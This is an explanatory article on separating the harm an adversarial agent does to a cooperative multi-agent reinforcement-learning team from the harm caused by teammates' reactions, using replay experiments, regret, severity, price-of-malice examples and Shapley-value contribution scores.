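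With pinning to the attacked run, the team earns 9 with or without the saboteur, so the adversary's part is 0 and the reaction appears to have lost the team 1 point. That is the correct loss for a false alarm, because covering for a courier who needs no help wastes a trip. But it is a badly misleading description of what happened, since the team would have lost three more parcels without the reaction. The interaction is 4 points in the team's favour, which is enough to turn the reaction's part from a loss of 1 into a gain of 3.

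Averages over many episodes can hide a similar reversal. If the teammates drive back in half of the episodes and cover in the other half, the reaction loss is 3 in some and −3 in the rest, so it averages 0. An investigator who saw only the average might conclude that the teammates hardly react.

### Compare the team with its best possible response

Keeping to the plan is a convenient but possibly low standard for judging a reaction. We can instead compare the teammates' result with the best they could have done against the same adversary. If covering is the best response, the couriers can earn at most 9 beside the saboteur, so 10 − 9 = 1 point of the original loss was unavoidable. The team earned 3, so the avoidable loss was 9 − 3 = 6.

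The avoidable loss is six points, twice the reaction loss. The teammates lost three of those points by driving back when they could have kept to the plan. The other three are what they would have gained by covering instead of keeping to the plan. These include some of the loss from missing work, so missing work can be avoidable if someone else can do it.

The two measures differ most for teammates that don't react at all. Couriers that keep to the plan beside the saboteur earn 6, so their reaction loss is 0, but their avoidable loss is 3. Similarly, the pair of agents that had to touch two buttons lost reward almost entirely to missing work, but retraining could prevent that loss.

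A designer who wants to know whether retraining could help should therefore look at the avoidable loss. Teammates can still have something to learn when the reaction loss is near zero. The unavoidable loss is what remains after the best retraining, and the team can recover it only by removing the adversary or changing the task, for example by adding a spare courier.

*Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) gives two formulas from which this split follows. *V*(π, ρ) is the expected team reward when the teammates follow policy π and the adversary follows policy ρ, with later rewards counting slightly less. The reference policy π₀ is the best policy for a team without an adversary, and *V*max is the reward that team earns with it. *V*min is the lowest reward this adversary could force on teammates that follow π₀.

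severity of ρ = (*V*max − *V*(π₀, ρ)) / (*V*max − *V*min)

regret of π against ρ = (highest *V*(π′, ρ) over all policies π′) − *V*(π, ρ)

Severity runs from 0, for an adversary that does no harm, to 1, for the worst possible one. Its numerator is the reference team's total loss. Adding and subtracting the highest reward that any teammates could earn against ρ turns the numerator into a sum:

*V*max − *V*(π₀, ρ) = (*V*max − highest *V*(π′, ρ)) + (highest *V*(π′, ρ) − *V*(π₀, ρ))

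The first bracket is the unavoidable loss. The second is the regret of the reference policy, which is the avoidable loss. The couriers lose 7 in total, of which 1 is unavoidable and 6 is avoidable. If the worst possible saboteur could reduce the reward to 0, this saboteur has a severity of 7/10.

Severity includes the teammates' reaction as well as the adversary's own contribution, because the formula fixes the teammates' policy but not their actions. A saboteur that lowers the couriers' reward by 7 points by destroying seven parcels has the same severity as one that lowers it by 7 points mostly by provoking a bad response.

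Severity also isn't comparable between tasks. Kazari and Dán used 15.3 and 4 as the highest and lowest values in a five-unit StarCraft battle, and 16 and 10 in a ten-unit one. A severity of 1 therefore means a loss of 11.3 points in the smaller battle and 6 in the larger one.

The regret formula fixes the adversary's policy, whereas pinning fixes the actions it took. Under regret, the adversary may therefore act differently in response to the teammates' new behaviour. The 9 points for covering are right only if the saboteur has no rule to block the side gate when it sees someone use it.

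### How much loss was avoidable in Kazari and Dán's tests

Kazari and Dán used severity to train teams as well as to describe adversaries. Many earlier methods train against the worst adversary that the learning algorithm can find, which may prepare the team poorly for a milder or different one. Their method, BATPAL, divides adversaries into bands by severity and trains one team policy against a harsh example from each band. The agents also learn to estimate from their observations which teammate might be an adversary and how severe it is.

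A short proof shows why the bands help. With four bands, the reference team loses at most a quarter of the range between *V*max and *V*min to any adversary in the mildest band. A policy trained for the worst case in that band can guarantee at least as much reward as the reference policy does. No policy can earn more than *V*max, so the trained policy's regret is at most a quarter of the range, which would be 2.5 points for the couriers, whose rewards run from 0 to 10. The guarantee weakens as severity rises, and the proof assumes that every agent sees the full state and that the policy was trained for the right band.

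Kazari and Dán tested teams against ten adversaries in each of four main tasks. They also trained a defender that knew which type of adversary it would face and had practised against it, as a rough stand-in for the best possible response. The table shows the results for the adversary from the most severe band. The StarCraft figures are win rates in percent, and the others are rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 100. The ordinary team trained with MAPPO, the same method that produced the reference policy.

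| Task | Ordinary team, no adversary | Ordinary team | BATPAL team | Defender that knew the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, five units | 96 | 0 | 70 | 73 |
| StarCraft, ten units | 100 | 55 | 78 | 84 |
| Food gathering | 97 | 6 | 35 | 62 |
| Covering landmarks | 99 | 58 | 73 | 82 |

In the five-unit battle, which Lin and colleagues also used, the ordinary team lost 96 percentage points, but the informed defender won 73% of its games against the same adversary. So at least 73 of the 96 points were avoidable for a team that knew what it was facing, and at most 23 were not. The same subtraction gives at least 29 avoidable points out of 45 in the larger battle, 56 out of 91 in food gathering and 24 out of 41 in the landmark task.

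These are lower limits because a better defender may exist. In the ten-unit battle, against an adversary trained purely to minimise the team reward, the BATPAL team won 89% of games and the informed defender won 87%. Apart from chance, a true best response would win at least as often as any other policy, so the informed defender may not be one. The StarCraft figures also measure lost wins, which can exaggerate a small loss of strength.

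Kazari and Dán conclude that BATPAL has almost no regret in many cases. This fits the result against the most severe adversary in the five-unit battle, where the gap to the informed defender was 3 points, but the gap varied a lot. Against the adversary from the second-mildest band, BATPAL won 55% of the time and the informed defender 94%. The best of the older methods won 39% there. Li and colleagues' method won 12%; it trains agents to judge who might be an adversary, but only against the worst case.

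Teammates that start an episode without knowing who the adversary is may be unable to prevent some of the avoidable loss. The couriers can't collect the abandoned parcels until they find out about them. If that takes until noon, they may be able to score at most 7 points, in which case 2 of the 6 "avoidable" points were avoidable only with hindsight. An investigator should therefore state what the ideal teammates would know. For judging a training method, it makes sense to give the ideal teammates only the information that real teammates can observe.

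But more information does not always help a trained team. Kazari and Dán replaced BATPAL's estimate of the adversary's type with the true type and tested the team against attacks it had not faced in training. In the five-unit battle, the team's win rate against the adversary trained to minimise reward fell from 72% to 34%, about the same as with no estimate. They explain that the type describes only how severe an attack is, and two equally severe attacks can call for different responses.

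Showing that a loss was unavoidable is especially hard. When an attacker trained to minimise reward controlled three of the ten units in the larger battle, BATPAL and two other methods won no games. The task may have become impossible, or all three methods may have failed to find a policy that works.

### When the threat of malice helps

The total loss can be negative, which means that a group does better with malicious members than without them. Game theorists found this in groups whose honest members each maximise their own reward instead of a shared team reward. The standard prediction for such a group is an equilibrium, in which no member can do better by changing only its own choice. A game may have several equilibria, some much worse for everyone than others.

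*When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) defines the price of malice as, roughly, the honest players' total cost in the worst equilibrium with a given number of malicious players, divided by their total cost in the worst equilibrium without any. A price above 1 means that malice does harm. The malicious players' own costs don't count, since they could otherwise raise the measured cost just by hurting themselves.

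Their example is a grid of computers whose owners can each pay 1 for antivirus software or risk an infection that costs *L*. A virus starts at a random computer and spreads to all unprotected computers connected to it. Malicious owners claim to be protected but are not. In a ten-by-ten grid with *L* = 10 where every second column is protected, no owner gains by adding or dropping the software. An unprotected computer belongs to a column of ten, so its chance of infection is 10/100 and its expected cost is 1, the same as the software.

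Now suppose one owner in a protected column between two unprotected ones is malicious and falsely claims to have protected their computer. That computer joins the two unprotected columns into a block of 21, and the expected cost for each of the 20 honest owners in the block rises from 1 to 2.1. The total for all 99 honest owners rises from 99 to 121. They don't know about the malicious owner and change nothing, so the whole loss of 22 is direct.

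Moscibroda and colleagues also studied owners who know how many malicious players there are, but not where, and who prepare for the worst case. Such owners may buy more protection, which also protects their neighbours. The researchers called this possible benefit the fear factor and defined it as 1 divided by the price of malice. They proved that it can't exceed 48/√π, or about 27, in this game, but the proof doesn't show that fear ever helps that much.

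Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2007) found a similar benefit in traffic networks and named it the "windfall of malice". Gairing's *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (2008) gives a small example. Three drivers share six roads, and each road takes as many minutes as there are drivers on it. Each driver can take a short route of two roads or a long route of three. If all three take their short routes, they share no roads and each trip takes 2 minutes. If all three take their long routes, each trip takes 5 minutes. A driver who switches alone to the short route still needs 5 minutes, because the others' long routes use the same roads, so the drivers can get stuck on the long routes.

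Suppose that each driver has a 5% chance of being malicious, in which case it drives on all six roads to slow everyone down. A long route has one more road than a short one, so a malicious driver can cause a delay in one more place. If the others still plan to take their long routes when they are honest, a driver expects 5.2 minutes on its own long route and 5.05 on its short one, so it switches, and the others have the same reason to switch. Gairing proved that in the only remaining equilibrium, all honest drivers take their short routes, and their average trip takes 2.2 minutes.

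The split from the courier example also applies here, in minutes instead of points. If the honest drivers had stayed on the long routes, the possible malice would have raised their average from 5 to 5.2 minutes, a direct loss of 0.2. Their caution then lowered it to 2.2, a reaction loss of −3, so the total loss is −2.8 minutes.

The drivers could have had 2-minute trips all along, and the threat only made them drop a bad habit. An adversary can't improve the result of a cooperative team that already earns the highest possible reward, but real trained teams may fall short of that maximum. If a team scores higher with an adversary than without one, and chance doesn't explain the difference, the investigator should suspect that the reference team was playing badly.

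*Fear in Mediation* examines whether a mediator, who suggests actions to the players, could obtain such benefits by design. In a large class of games, including the traffic games of Babaioff and colleagues, no mediator can improve on the best equilibrium.

Chakrabarty, Karande and Sangwan (2009) come closer to measuring the unavoidable loss in *The Effect of Malice on Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games*. They put all the honest traffic under one coordinator, so selfishness no longer adds to its delay. The traffic uses parallel links whose delay rises linearly with use, and a malicious player controls a fraction α of it. They proved that the honest traffic's total delay is at most 1 + α/2 times its share of the lowest total delay possible without malice. If 10% of the traffic is malicious, the increase is therefore at most 5%. This bound depends on the shape of the network. If there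 is also a path that runs through every link, the malicious player can send all its traffic along it, and the harm grows in proportion to the number of links.

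## Rerun the task with teammates' actions held fixed

In a simulator, an investigator can separate the direct loss from the reaction loss by comparing four runs that start from the same situation.

| Run | Agent in the adversary's place | Teammates |
|---|---|---|
| Reference run | Competent agent | Choose their own actions |
| Idle run | Agent that does nothing | Repeat their actions from the reference run |
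| Pinned attack | Adversary | Repeat their actions from the reference run |
| Free attack | Adversary | Choose their own actions |

Subtracting the team rewards of these runs gives each part of the loss:

missing work = reference run − idle run

active obstruction = idle run − pinned attack

reaction loss = pinned attack − free attack

The direct loss is the sum of missing work and active obstruction. In the courier example, the four runs earn 10, 7, 6 and 3 points.

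The investigator should make the reference run and the free attack first, because the other runs reuse their actions. In the pinned attack, the adversary should repeat its actions from the free attack. A trained adversary responds to its teammates, so if it chose its own actions, it might act differently when they didn't react to it, and the reaction loss would include the effect of that change. Letting it choose would help measure how much harm it could do to teammates that ignore it, which is a different question.

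*Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, a 2023 paper on measuring agents' contributions, points out that an idle agent can still get in its teammates' way and still appears in their observations. Few simulators let an investigator remove an agent during a run, and some have no idle action. Pinning the teammates' actions stops them from reacting to the sight of the idle agent, but they can still bump into it, so the investigator should report where it stands.

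### What to save from each run

Each run's log must include the starting state, every agent's action at every step, the random draws and the team reward. Saving the probability that each teammate's policy assigned to each possible action also helps.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) gives a longer list for systems that reach a decision, such as a credit assessment, through a series of model and tool calls. It adds the exact rule that computes the outcome, the software and hardware versions, and any outside information the system read. A rerun must also block repeats of tool calls with irreversible effects, such as payments, and record that it blocked them. Recording how each random draw was generated takes no extra work if designers plan for it, but they can't add that record afterwards.

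A saved state can match the original exactly when restored and still lack information needed to reproduce the rest of the run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment for AI agents and continued from each with a fixed script in place of a model. The environment's tools failed at random in either 5% or 20% of calls. The restored copies were identical to the saved states, yet their continuations differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases at the 5% failure rate and 20 of 24 at the 20% rate. The environment drew its random numbers from a single sequence, and the saved states did not include the position in that sequence. When they saved the position too, all 24 continuations matched.

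Comparing copies of the same state would have missed this fault, because all five copies restarted from the same wrong position and so always agreed. Comparing final grades would have missed it too, because the script retried each failed call until it worked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend comparing a restored run with the original run and publishing how often they agree. For a team, the investigator can repeat the reference run with every action and random draw held fixed. If the reward changes, the replay is faulty.

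Teams of language models are harder to replay. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a model on another company's servers, none of four repeated calls gave the same answer, although all 34 did on a system they controlled. Mahale cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which one prompt produced 80 different answers in 1,000 tries with random sampling turned off. The answers differed because the server processed requests in batches of varying size, which slightly changed the arithmetic.

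### Pinning also stops useful adjustments

Pinning teammates' actions stops them from reacting to the adversary, but also from adjusting to anything else. A soldier's pinned action may be to shoot an enemy that has moved out of range, or the soldier may die before finishing its actions. When an action is impossible, the investigator needs a fallback rule, such as having the soldier stand still, and should count how often the rule applies.

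How much this matters depends on the task. *SMACv2* (2022) tested StarCraft policies that received only the agent's identity and the number of the current step. Such a policy follows a schedule of actions, much as a pinned teammate does, although training can adapt the schedule to the usual course of a battle. These policies won often on many maps of the original StarCraft benchmark, but they could not learn to play well on four maps, including one with five marines against six. On maps like those, a pinned team might lose badly after a small disturbance. The subtraction would then include that defeat in the direct loss and make the free teammates' reaction look large and helpful, even if they only aimed at enemies that had moved.

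### Hide the adversary from its teammates

An investigator can instead let the teammates choose their actions but change what they see. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) did this in contests between two simulated robots. In one contest, a runner wins by crossing a finish line and a blocker wins by stopping it. The researchers trained an adversary to play the blocker against a runner with a fixed policy. The adversary never stood up. It fell to the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

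To test whether seeing the adversary caused this, the researchers gave the runner a false, constant position for its opponent, typical of the start of a game. The table shows how often the blocker won.

| Blocker | Runner sees its opponent | Runner sees a constant position |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

A lifeless blocker, like the agent in an idle run, won less than 1% of games against the ordinary runner. So a body on the ground did almost no harm by itself, and nearly all of the adversary's success came from the runner's reaction to seeing the adversary.

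The normal blocker won 31 percentage points more often when the runner could not see it, because hiding it also deprived the runner of useful information. An investigator who uses this method should therefore also hide the competent agent in a comparison run. Here, the loss of information strengthens the conclusion, since the runner beat the adversary 99% of the time despite it.

This was a two-player contest with opposite goals, so there was no shared reward and no work for the adversary to neglect. The percentages therefore don't apply to a team. In a team, an agent that can't see a loyal partner may fail to coordinate with it, and an adversary leaves its job undone even when its teammates can't see it.

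Gleave and colleagues also measured how unusual the activity inside the runner's network was, which Liu and colleagues did not do for their teams. The activity was most unusual against the adversary. It was almost as unusual against a blocker that moved at random, but that blocker won less than 1% of games. Unfamiliar observations alone were therefore not enough to defeat the runner, and the adversary had learned to produce particularly harmful ones.

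Retraining the runner against this adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. This repaired the runner's reaction but left the runner open to physical obstruction. A new adversary trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the old one had, by lying down where the runner would trip over it.

In a team, hiding an agent can also mean cutting off its messages. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) put one self-interested agent into a cooperative team whose policies stayed fixed. Its teammates' performance fell, and fell significantly when the agent could send messages. Their performance recovered once they were allowed to adapt. The difference between runs with and without messages suggests how much harm the messages caused, but the agent may also have moved differently when it could communicate.

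### Change one belief inside a teammate

A more selective method changes only a teammate's estimates about another agent. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained networks that first estimate facts people can understand, such as a teammate's position, the direction it faces and whether it is carrying soup, and then choose an action from those estimates alone. An investigator can therefore overwrite one estimate and leave the others unchanged.

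Grupen tested pairs of agents in a cooking game. In one pair, one agent brought tomatoes to the pot while the other carried dishes and delivered the soup. Overwriting everything they believed about each other made their reward collapse. In another pair, each agent cooked on its own side of the kitchen, and the same change did not lower their reward.

Grupen overwrote the coordinating pair's beliefs one at a time, and reward fell only when the overwritten belief was the direction the teammate faced. To check whether reward fell just because the network had never received the new value before, Grupen tried both familiar and unfamiliar directions, and it fell with both. New agents trained without an estimate of direction came to rely on whether the teammate was carrying soup.

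These tests had no adversary, and they measured how much a team depends on a belief, not a reaction loss. To measure the part of a reaction that passes through one belief, an investigator would replace the teammate's estimate with the one it had at the same step of the reference run. The other agents could still react. In a game where agents clean a river so that fruit will grow, changing what one agent believed about a second made it collide with a third.

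The method also requires agents built in this way. Grupen found that these agents could score as well as ordinary ones if training did not weight accurate estimates too heavily.

| Method | What the investigator controls | Reactions that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning | Teammates' actions | None |
| Hiding | What teammates observe of the adversary | Reactions to its effects on the rest of the task |
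| Changing a belief | One estimate inside a teammate | Reactions through other beliefs and other agents |

Only pinning gives the direct loss as defined for the couriers. The other two methods are better for finding out how the teammates' reaction came about.

### Chance can pass for a reaction

Suppose that roadworks close one of two roads at random each day, and a courier always takes the open one. In the reference run, the north road is open. If the investigator runs the pinned attack with new random draws, the courier always takes the north road and gets stuck half the time. Its late parcel then counts as direct loss, although the saboteur did not cause the delay.

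Running more episodes does not remove this error. The new draws lower the average reward under attack when teammates' actions are held fixed, but not when teammates are free to react, so the investigator overstates the direct loss and understates the reaction loss by the same amount.

Chance differences between runs can also look like reactions. A teammate that chooses between two equally good routes by tossing a coin will choose differently in half of all pairs of runs, even if the adversary has no influence on it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran the same script twice from the same state without fixing the random draws. At the higher failure rate, the two runs differed in 18 of 24 cases.

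The remedy is common random numbers, which means reusing the same random draws across runs. Each draw should depend only on the episode, the agent and the step, so that the roadworks on a given day are the same in all four runs. Starting the runs from the same seed (the number from which a computer generates its random sequence) isn't enough, because if the adversary causes one extra draw, every later draw shifts by one place.

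Common random numbers also save computing time. If the rewards in two paired runs have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the variance of their difference is a tenth of what it would be for independent runs, so an investigator needs a tenth as many pairs for the same precision.

Some chance differences remain even so. Suppose a soldier would attack, hold or retreat with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% beside a loyal partner, and 40%, 30% and 30% beside the adversary. The usual way to pick an action is to draw a number between 0 and 1 and see where it falls:

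| Random number | Beside a loyal partner | Beside the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | Attack | Attack |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Attack | Hold |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Hold | Hold |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | Hold | Retreat |
| 0.8 to 1 | Retreat | Retreat |

The soldier's action changes in 20% of cases, although switching from attack to retreat in 10% of cases would be enough to produce the new probabilities. A technique called maximal coupling draws the two actions jointly so that they match as often as possible, here 90% of the time. This requires both sets of probabilities, which is one reason to save them.

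The gap can be much larger for language models, which choose each word or piece of a word from a long list. In Mahale's simulations with 100,000 options and a shift of 18 percentage points, maximal coupling kept 82% of choices the same, while sharing the random number kept as few as 0.4%. The simulations used artificial probabilities, so a real model's figures may be quite different.

### A four-step example

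Chance causes particular trouble when an investigator changes one action and lets the run continue. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses this approach to find which step caused a language-model agent to fail. The method redraws the agent's action at one step, runs the rest of the task with new random draws and compares the outcomes. Shah recognises that an early step with no influence can then appear to matter, because the rerun also redraws the later step that does affect the outcome.

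Mahale shows how bad this can get with a chain of four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1:

1. A coin toss that affects nothing.
2. A coin toss that affects the outcome. It stands for retrieving a piece of information.
3. Another coin toss that affects nothing.
4. An action that copies step 2 if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.9, and does the opposite otherwise.

The outcome is the average of the values at steps 2 and 4. For a team, we can think of step 2 as the adversary's action and step 4 as a teammate's response. In the original run, the steps produce 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the outcome is 1. The random number at step 4 is 0.77. A step's score is the average outcome after redrawing that step, minus the original outcome of 1.

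With fresh randomness, redrawing step 1 also means tossing new coins at steps 2 and 3. Step 2 then equals 1 in half of the reruns, and so does step 4, so the average outcome is 0.5 and step 1 scores −0.50. Redrawing step 2 gives the same average, so the decisive step 2 gets the same score as the irrelevant step 1. Mahale proved that this happens on every run of the chain.

With common random numbers, redrawing step 1 changes nothing else, so step 1 scores 0. When the investigator redraws step 2, it stays at 1 half the time, and the outcome is still 1. The other half, it becomes 0, step 4 copies it because 0.77 is below 0.9, and the outcome is 0. The average outcome is 0.5, so step 2 scores −0.50.

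Pinning step 4 at 1 divides that score into a direct effect and a mediated effect. With step 4 pinned, the outcome is 1 when step 2 is 1 and 0.5 when step 2 is 0. The average is 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The remaining −0.25 is the mediated effect, which occurs because step 4 responds.

| Step | Fresh randomness | Common random numbers | Direct | Mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, irrelevant | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
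| 2, decisive | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3, irrelevant | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, responds to step 2 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

Shah instead blames the latest step whose score is clearly different from zero. In 60 test runs of the chain, this rule always picked step 4, while step 2 had the largest score with common random numbers in 52 of them. Mahale considers neither answer wrong. Shah's rule finds the point after which the outcome was settled, and the largest score finds the action that made the difference. An investigator who wants to divide a team's loss needs to find that action.

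### The decisive step can also score zero

Suppose the random number at step 4 is 0.95, so step 4 does the opposite of step 2. The original run has a 1 at step 2 and a 0 at step 4, and the outcome is 0.5. If step 2 becomes 0, step 4 becomes 1 and the outcome is still 0.5. With common random numbers, the decisive step therefore scores 0, the same as the irrelevant ones.

Pinning step 4 at 0 shows that step 2 does matter. The outcome is then 0.5 when step 2 is 1 and 0 when step 2 is 0. The average is 0.25, so the direct effect is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. The mediated effect of +0.25 cancels it.

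This happens in about one run in ten. Mahale found 18 such runs among 300, and step 2 scored zero in all of them. Repeating those runs would not help, because the cancellation is exact. The cancellation depends on steps 2 and 4 having equal weight in the outcome, and it never occurred at the five other weights Mahale tried.

In a team, the equivalent is an adversary whose teammates fully make up for the harm it does. An investigator who runs the pinned attack only on episodes the team lost would miss these cases.

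A score can also be zero because the redrawn action is the same as the original. This happens when an agent always takes the same action in a given situation, however important that action is. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often the two actions differed. Replacing the adversary with a competent agent mostly avoids this problem, since the two agents usually act differently.

### Pins that the policy would rarely choose

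Pinning can force an agent to do something it would rarely do. In the original version of the chain, the pin holds step 4 at 1. Without the pin, step 4 would produce a 1 with 90% probability if step 2 is still 1 after the redraw, but with only 10% probability if step 2 has become 0.

Mahale calls this probability the plausibility of the pin and warns against averaging it over both cases, because the average is 50% no matter how reliably step 4 copies step 2. The table shows Mahale's measurements for two levels of reliability.

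| How often step 4 copies step 2 | Plausibility if step 2 stayed the same | Plausibility if step 2 changed | Both cases together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.899 | 0.097 | 0.483 |
| 99% | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.482 |

The figure for runs where step 2 changed matters most, because the pin makes little difference in the other runs. When that figure is low, Mahale advises treating the mediated effect as a rough range rather than an exact amount.

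But a low figure is hard to avoid, since a teammate that reacts strongly to the adversary is by definition unlikely to repeat what it did in the reference run. In the table, the pin is least plausible when step 4 follows step 2 most reliably. So the pinned attack is most artificial when the reaction matters most. The subtraction is still valid, because the direct loss describes an artificial situation anyway, but the reaction loss may not be a realistic target for retraining.

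The investigator can compute the probability that each teammate's policy gives to its pinned action at each step of the pinned attack. The product of these probabilities over a long episode is tiny even when the actions are sensible, so it is more useful to report the typical probability per step and the share of steps where it was very low. If most of the implausible actions fall in a few steps, the investigator can look at what happened there. It is unusual but possible for a soldier to keep shooting at an enemy while its partner hides, but a soldier shooting at an empty field mostly shows that the pinned action no longer suits the state of the battle.

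### No study seems to have made all four runs

No published study appears to have done all four runs with a trained adversary in a cooperative team. Gleave and colleagues came close by testing a normal opponent, an inactive one and an adversary, but they studied two-player contests and hid the adversary from the victim instead of holding the victim's actions fixed.

Li and colleagues, who designed the attack that rewards an adversary for influencing its teammates, described how the teammates reacted in a StarCraft battle of ten marines against eleven. The attacked team split into two groups, so some marines faced the full enemy force while others were still on their way, and the team spread its shots over many enemies. This is good evidence that the teammates fought badly, but we can't tell how much reward they lost by doing so without rerunning the attack with their actions held fixed.

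*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same criticism of that study, arguing that the team may have failed just because it lost an ally. In its own experiments, making one agent act at random was enough to greatly raise the failure rate. But, as with the randomly acting Stalker, this comparison does not isolate the effect of losing that agent's work.

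Methods for explaining or training ordinary teams provide some of what is needed. *MACIE* (2025) replaces one agent's actions and lets the others respond, so it measures the total effect but not the direct effect. *COSAC* (2026) separates an action's direct effect from its effect through teammates that act later, to give each agent the right training signal. Leaving out the indirect effect did no harm, and sometimes helped slightly, when later teammates did not systematically respond to earlier actions. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) defines interventions that set an agent's action to what it would have been in another run, which is the basis for tracing one action's effect through an episode.

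The missing experiment does not look especially difficult for simulated teams. Researchers have already trained adversaries, and rerunning an attack with teammates' actions held fixed requires only recorded actions and a simulator that can repeat its random draws.

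## Measure each agent's contribution by removing or replacing it

Holding teammates' actions fixed requires a simulator that can replay a run exactly. An investigator without one can still remove or replace an agent and compare the team's rewards. Researchers have built several contribution scores on this idea, mostly to train ordinary teams or to find their weakest members. These scores can differ a lot for the same adversary, partly because only some let the teammates react to the change.

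### Scores that hold teammates' actions fixed

Wolpert and Tumer studied difference rewards in 2001 as a way to train agents that share one reward. The score is the team reward minus what the team would have earned if one agent had acted differently and all the others had done exactly the same:

difference reward of agent *i* = *R*(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) − *R*(*c*, *a*₋ᵢ)

Here *a*ᵢ is the agent's action, *a*₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's actions, and *c* is a substitute action, such as doing nothing.

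In the courier example, the saboteur blocked the gate, two teammates drove back to the depot, and the team earned 3 points instead of 10. A difference reward keeps the teammates driving back whatever the other courier does. If that courier were idle, its three parcels would stay at the depot and the needless trip would make two more late, so the team would earn 5. The saboteur's score is therefore 3 − 5 = −2. Other substitutes give other scores:

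| What replaces the sabotage | Team reward if teammates still drive back | Saboteur's score |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 5 | −2 |
| A loyal courier's work | 8 | −5 |
| The saboteur's own usual behaviour | 3 | 0 |

None of these scores includes the harm from the teammates' decision to drive back, since they drive back in both of the runs compared. The −5 is the adversary's part of the loss when the teammates repeat their actions from the attacked run.

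The zero comes from a version called the aristocrat utility, which *COSAC* extends to agents that act in turn. It compares the result of an agent's action with the average result of the actions its policy might have chosen. This works well for training because the agent learns which of its actions are better than its usual ones. But, as with Mahale's redrawn actions, a saboteur that always does the same thing scores zero however much damage it does.

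COMA, a training method by Foerster and colleagues (2018), makes a similar comparison at each step of an episode. It trains a critic, a network that estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the future reward if the agents take the joint action *a* in situation *s* and then follow their policies. Agent *i*'s score is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) − Σ π*ᵢ*(*a*′) *Q*(*s*, (*a*′, *a*₋ᵢ))

where the sum runs over the actions *a*′ the agent could have taken, weighted by the probability π*ᵢ*(*a*′) that its policy gives them. The subtracted average is the counterfactual baseline.

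COMA holds teammates' actions fixed only for the current step, but the critic's estimate covers the rest of the episode, when teammates can respond. If a marine walks off and a comrade follows it one step later, the estimated loss from that reaction counts toward the first marine's score. But the baseline uses the marine's own policy, so an adversary that always walks off in that situation still scores zero.

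If agents act in a set order, later agents can respond within the same round, so *COSAC* keeps only the earlier agents' actions fixed and averages over the later agents' possible responses.

### Removing an agent and rerunning the task

The leave-one-out score lets all the teammates react. Let *v*(*S*) be the average team reward when only the agents in group *S* take part, and let *N* be the full team:

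leave-one-out score of agent *i* = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

If an investigator removes the saboteur and the other three couriers keep to the plan, they deliver their seven parcels on time, so the saboteur's score is 3 − 7 = −4. This covers the 1 point of active obstruction and the 3 points of reaction loss. It leaves out the 3 points of missing work, because nobody delivers the saboteur's parcels in either run. Replacing the saboteur with a loyal courier gives 3 − 10 = −7, which is the total loss with its sign reversed.

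The score also depends on what the teammates do once the agent is gone. If they notice its absence and divide its parcels among themselves, they might earn 9, and the saboteur's score becomes −6 even though its own behavior hasn't changed. The score drops because the teammates adapt better to a missing agent than to a hostile one.

| Score | What takes the agent's place | Can teammates react? |
|---|---|---|
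| Difference reward | A chosen substitute action | No |
| COMA | The average of its own possible actions at one step | Only at later steps |
| Leave-one-out | Nothing | Yes |
| Shapley value | Nothing, in teams of every size | Yes |

### A Shapley value for a saboteur

Leave-one-out tests each agent only against the full team. The Shapley value instead builds the team one member at a time, records how much each agent adds when it joins, and averages over every possible order. Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, use it to define how much a language model adds to a group of models. For a team of *n* agents the formula is

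Shapley value of agent *i* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every group *S* that doesn't contain agent *i*, and |*S*| is the number of agents in *S*. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before agent *i*.

An invented team has two loyal couriers, A and B, and a saboteur, C. Either loyal courier earns 4 points alone, and together they earn 10 because they can divide the town. C earns nothing alone. C and one loyal courier together earn 3, and all three together earn 5.

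| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 6 | −5 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 4 | −5 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2 |

The Shapley values add up to 5, the reward of the full team. Shapley's rule is the only one that always divides the full team's reward exactly, gives interchangeable agents equal shares, gives nothing to an agent that never changes any result, and, when games are added together, gives each agent the sum of its shares in the separate games. The averaging used to compute Shapley values can also divide one action's effect among the teammates who passed it on.

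The leave-one-out scores here are 2, 2 and −5, which add up to −1 rather than the team's reward of 5. But C's −5 is more useful for deciding whether to expel C, since doing so would raise the reward from 5 to 10. C's Shapley value is less negative because it also counts teams in which C had little or nothing to spoil.

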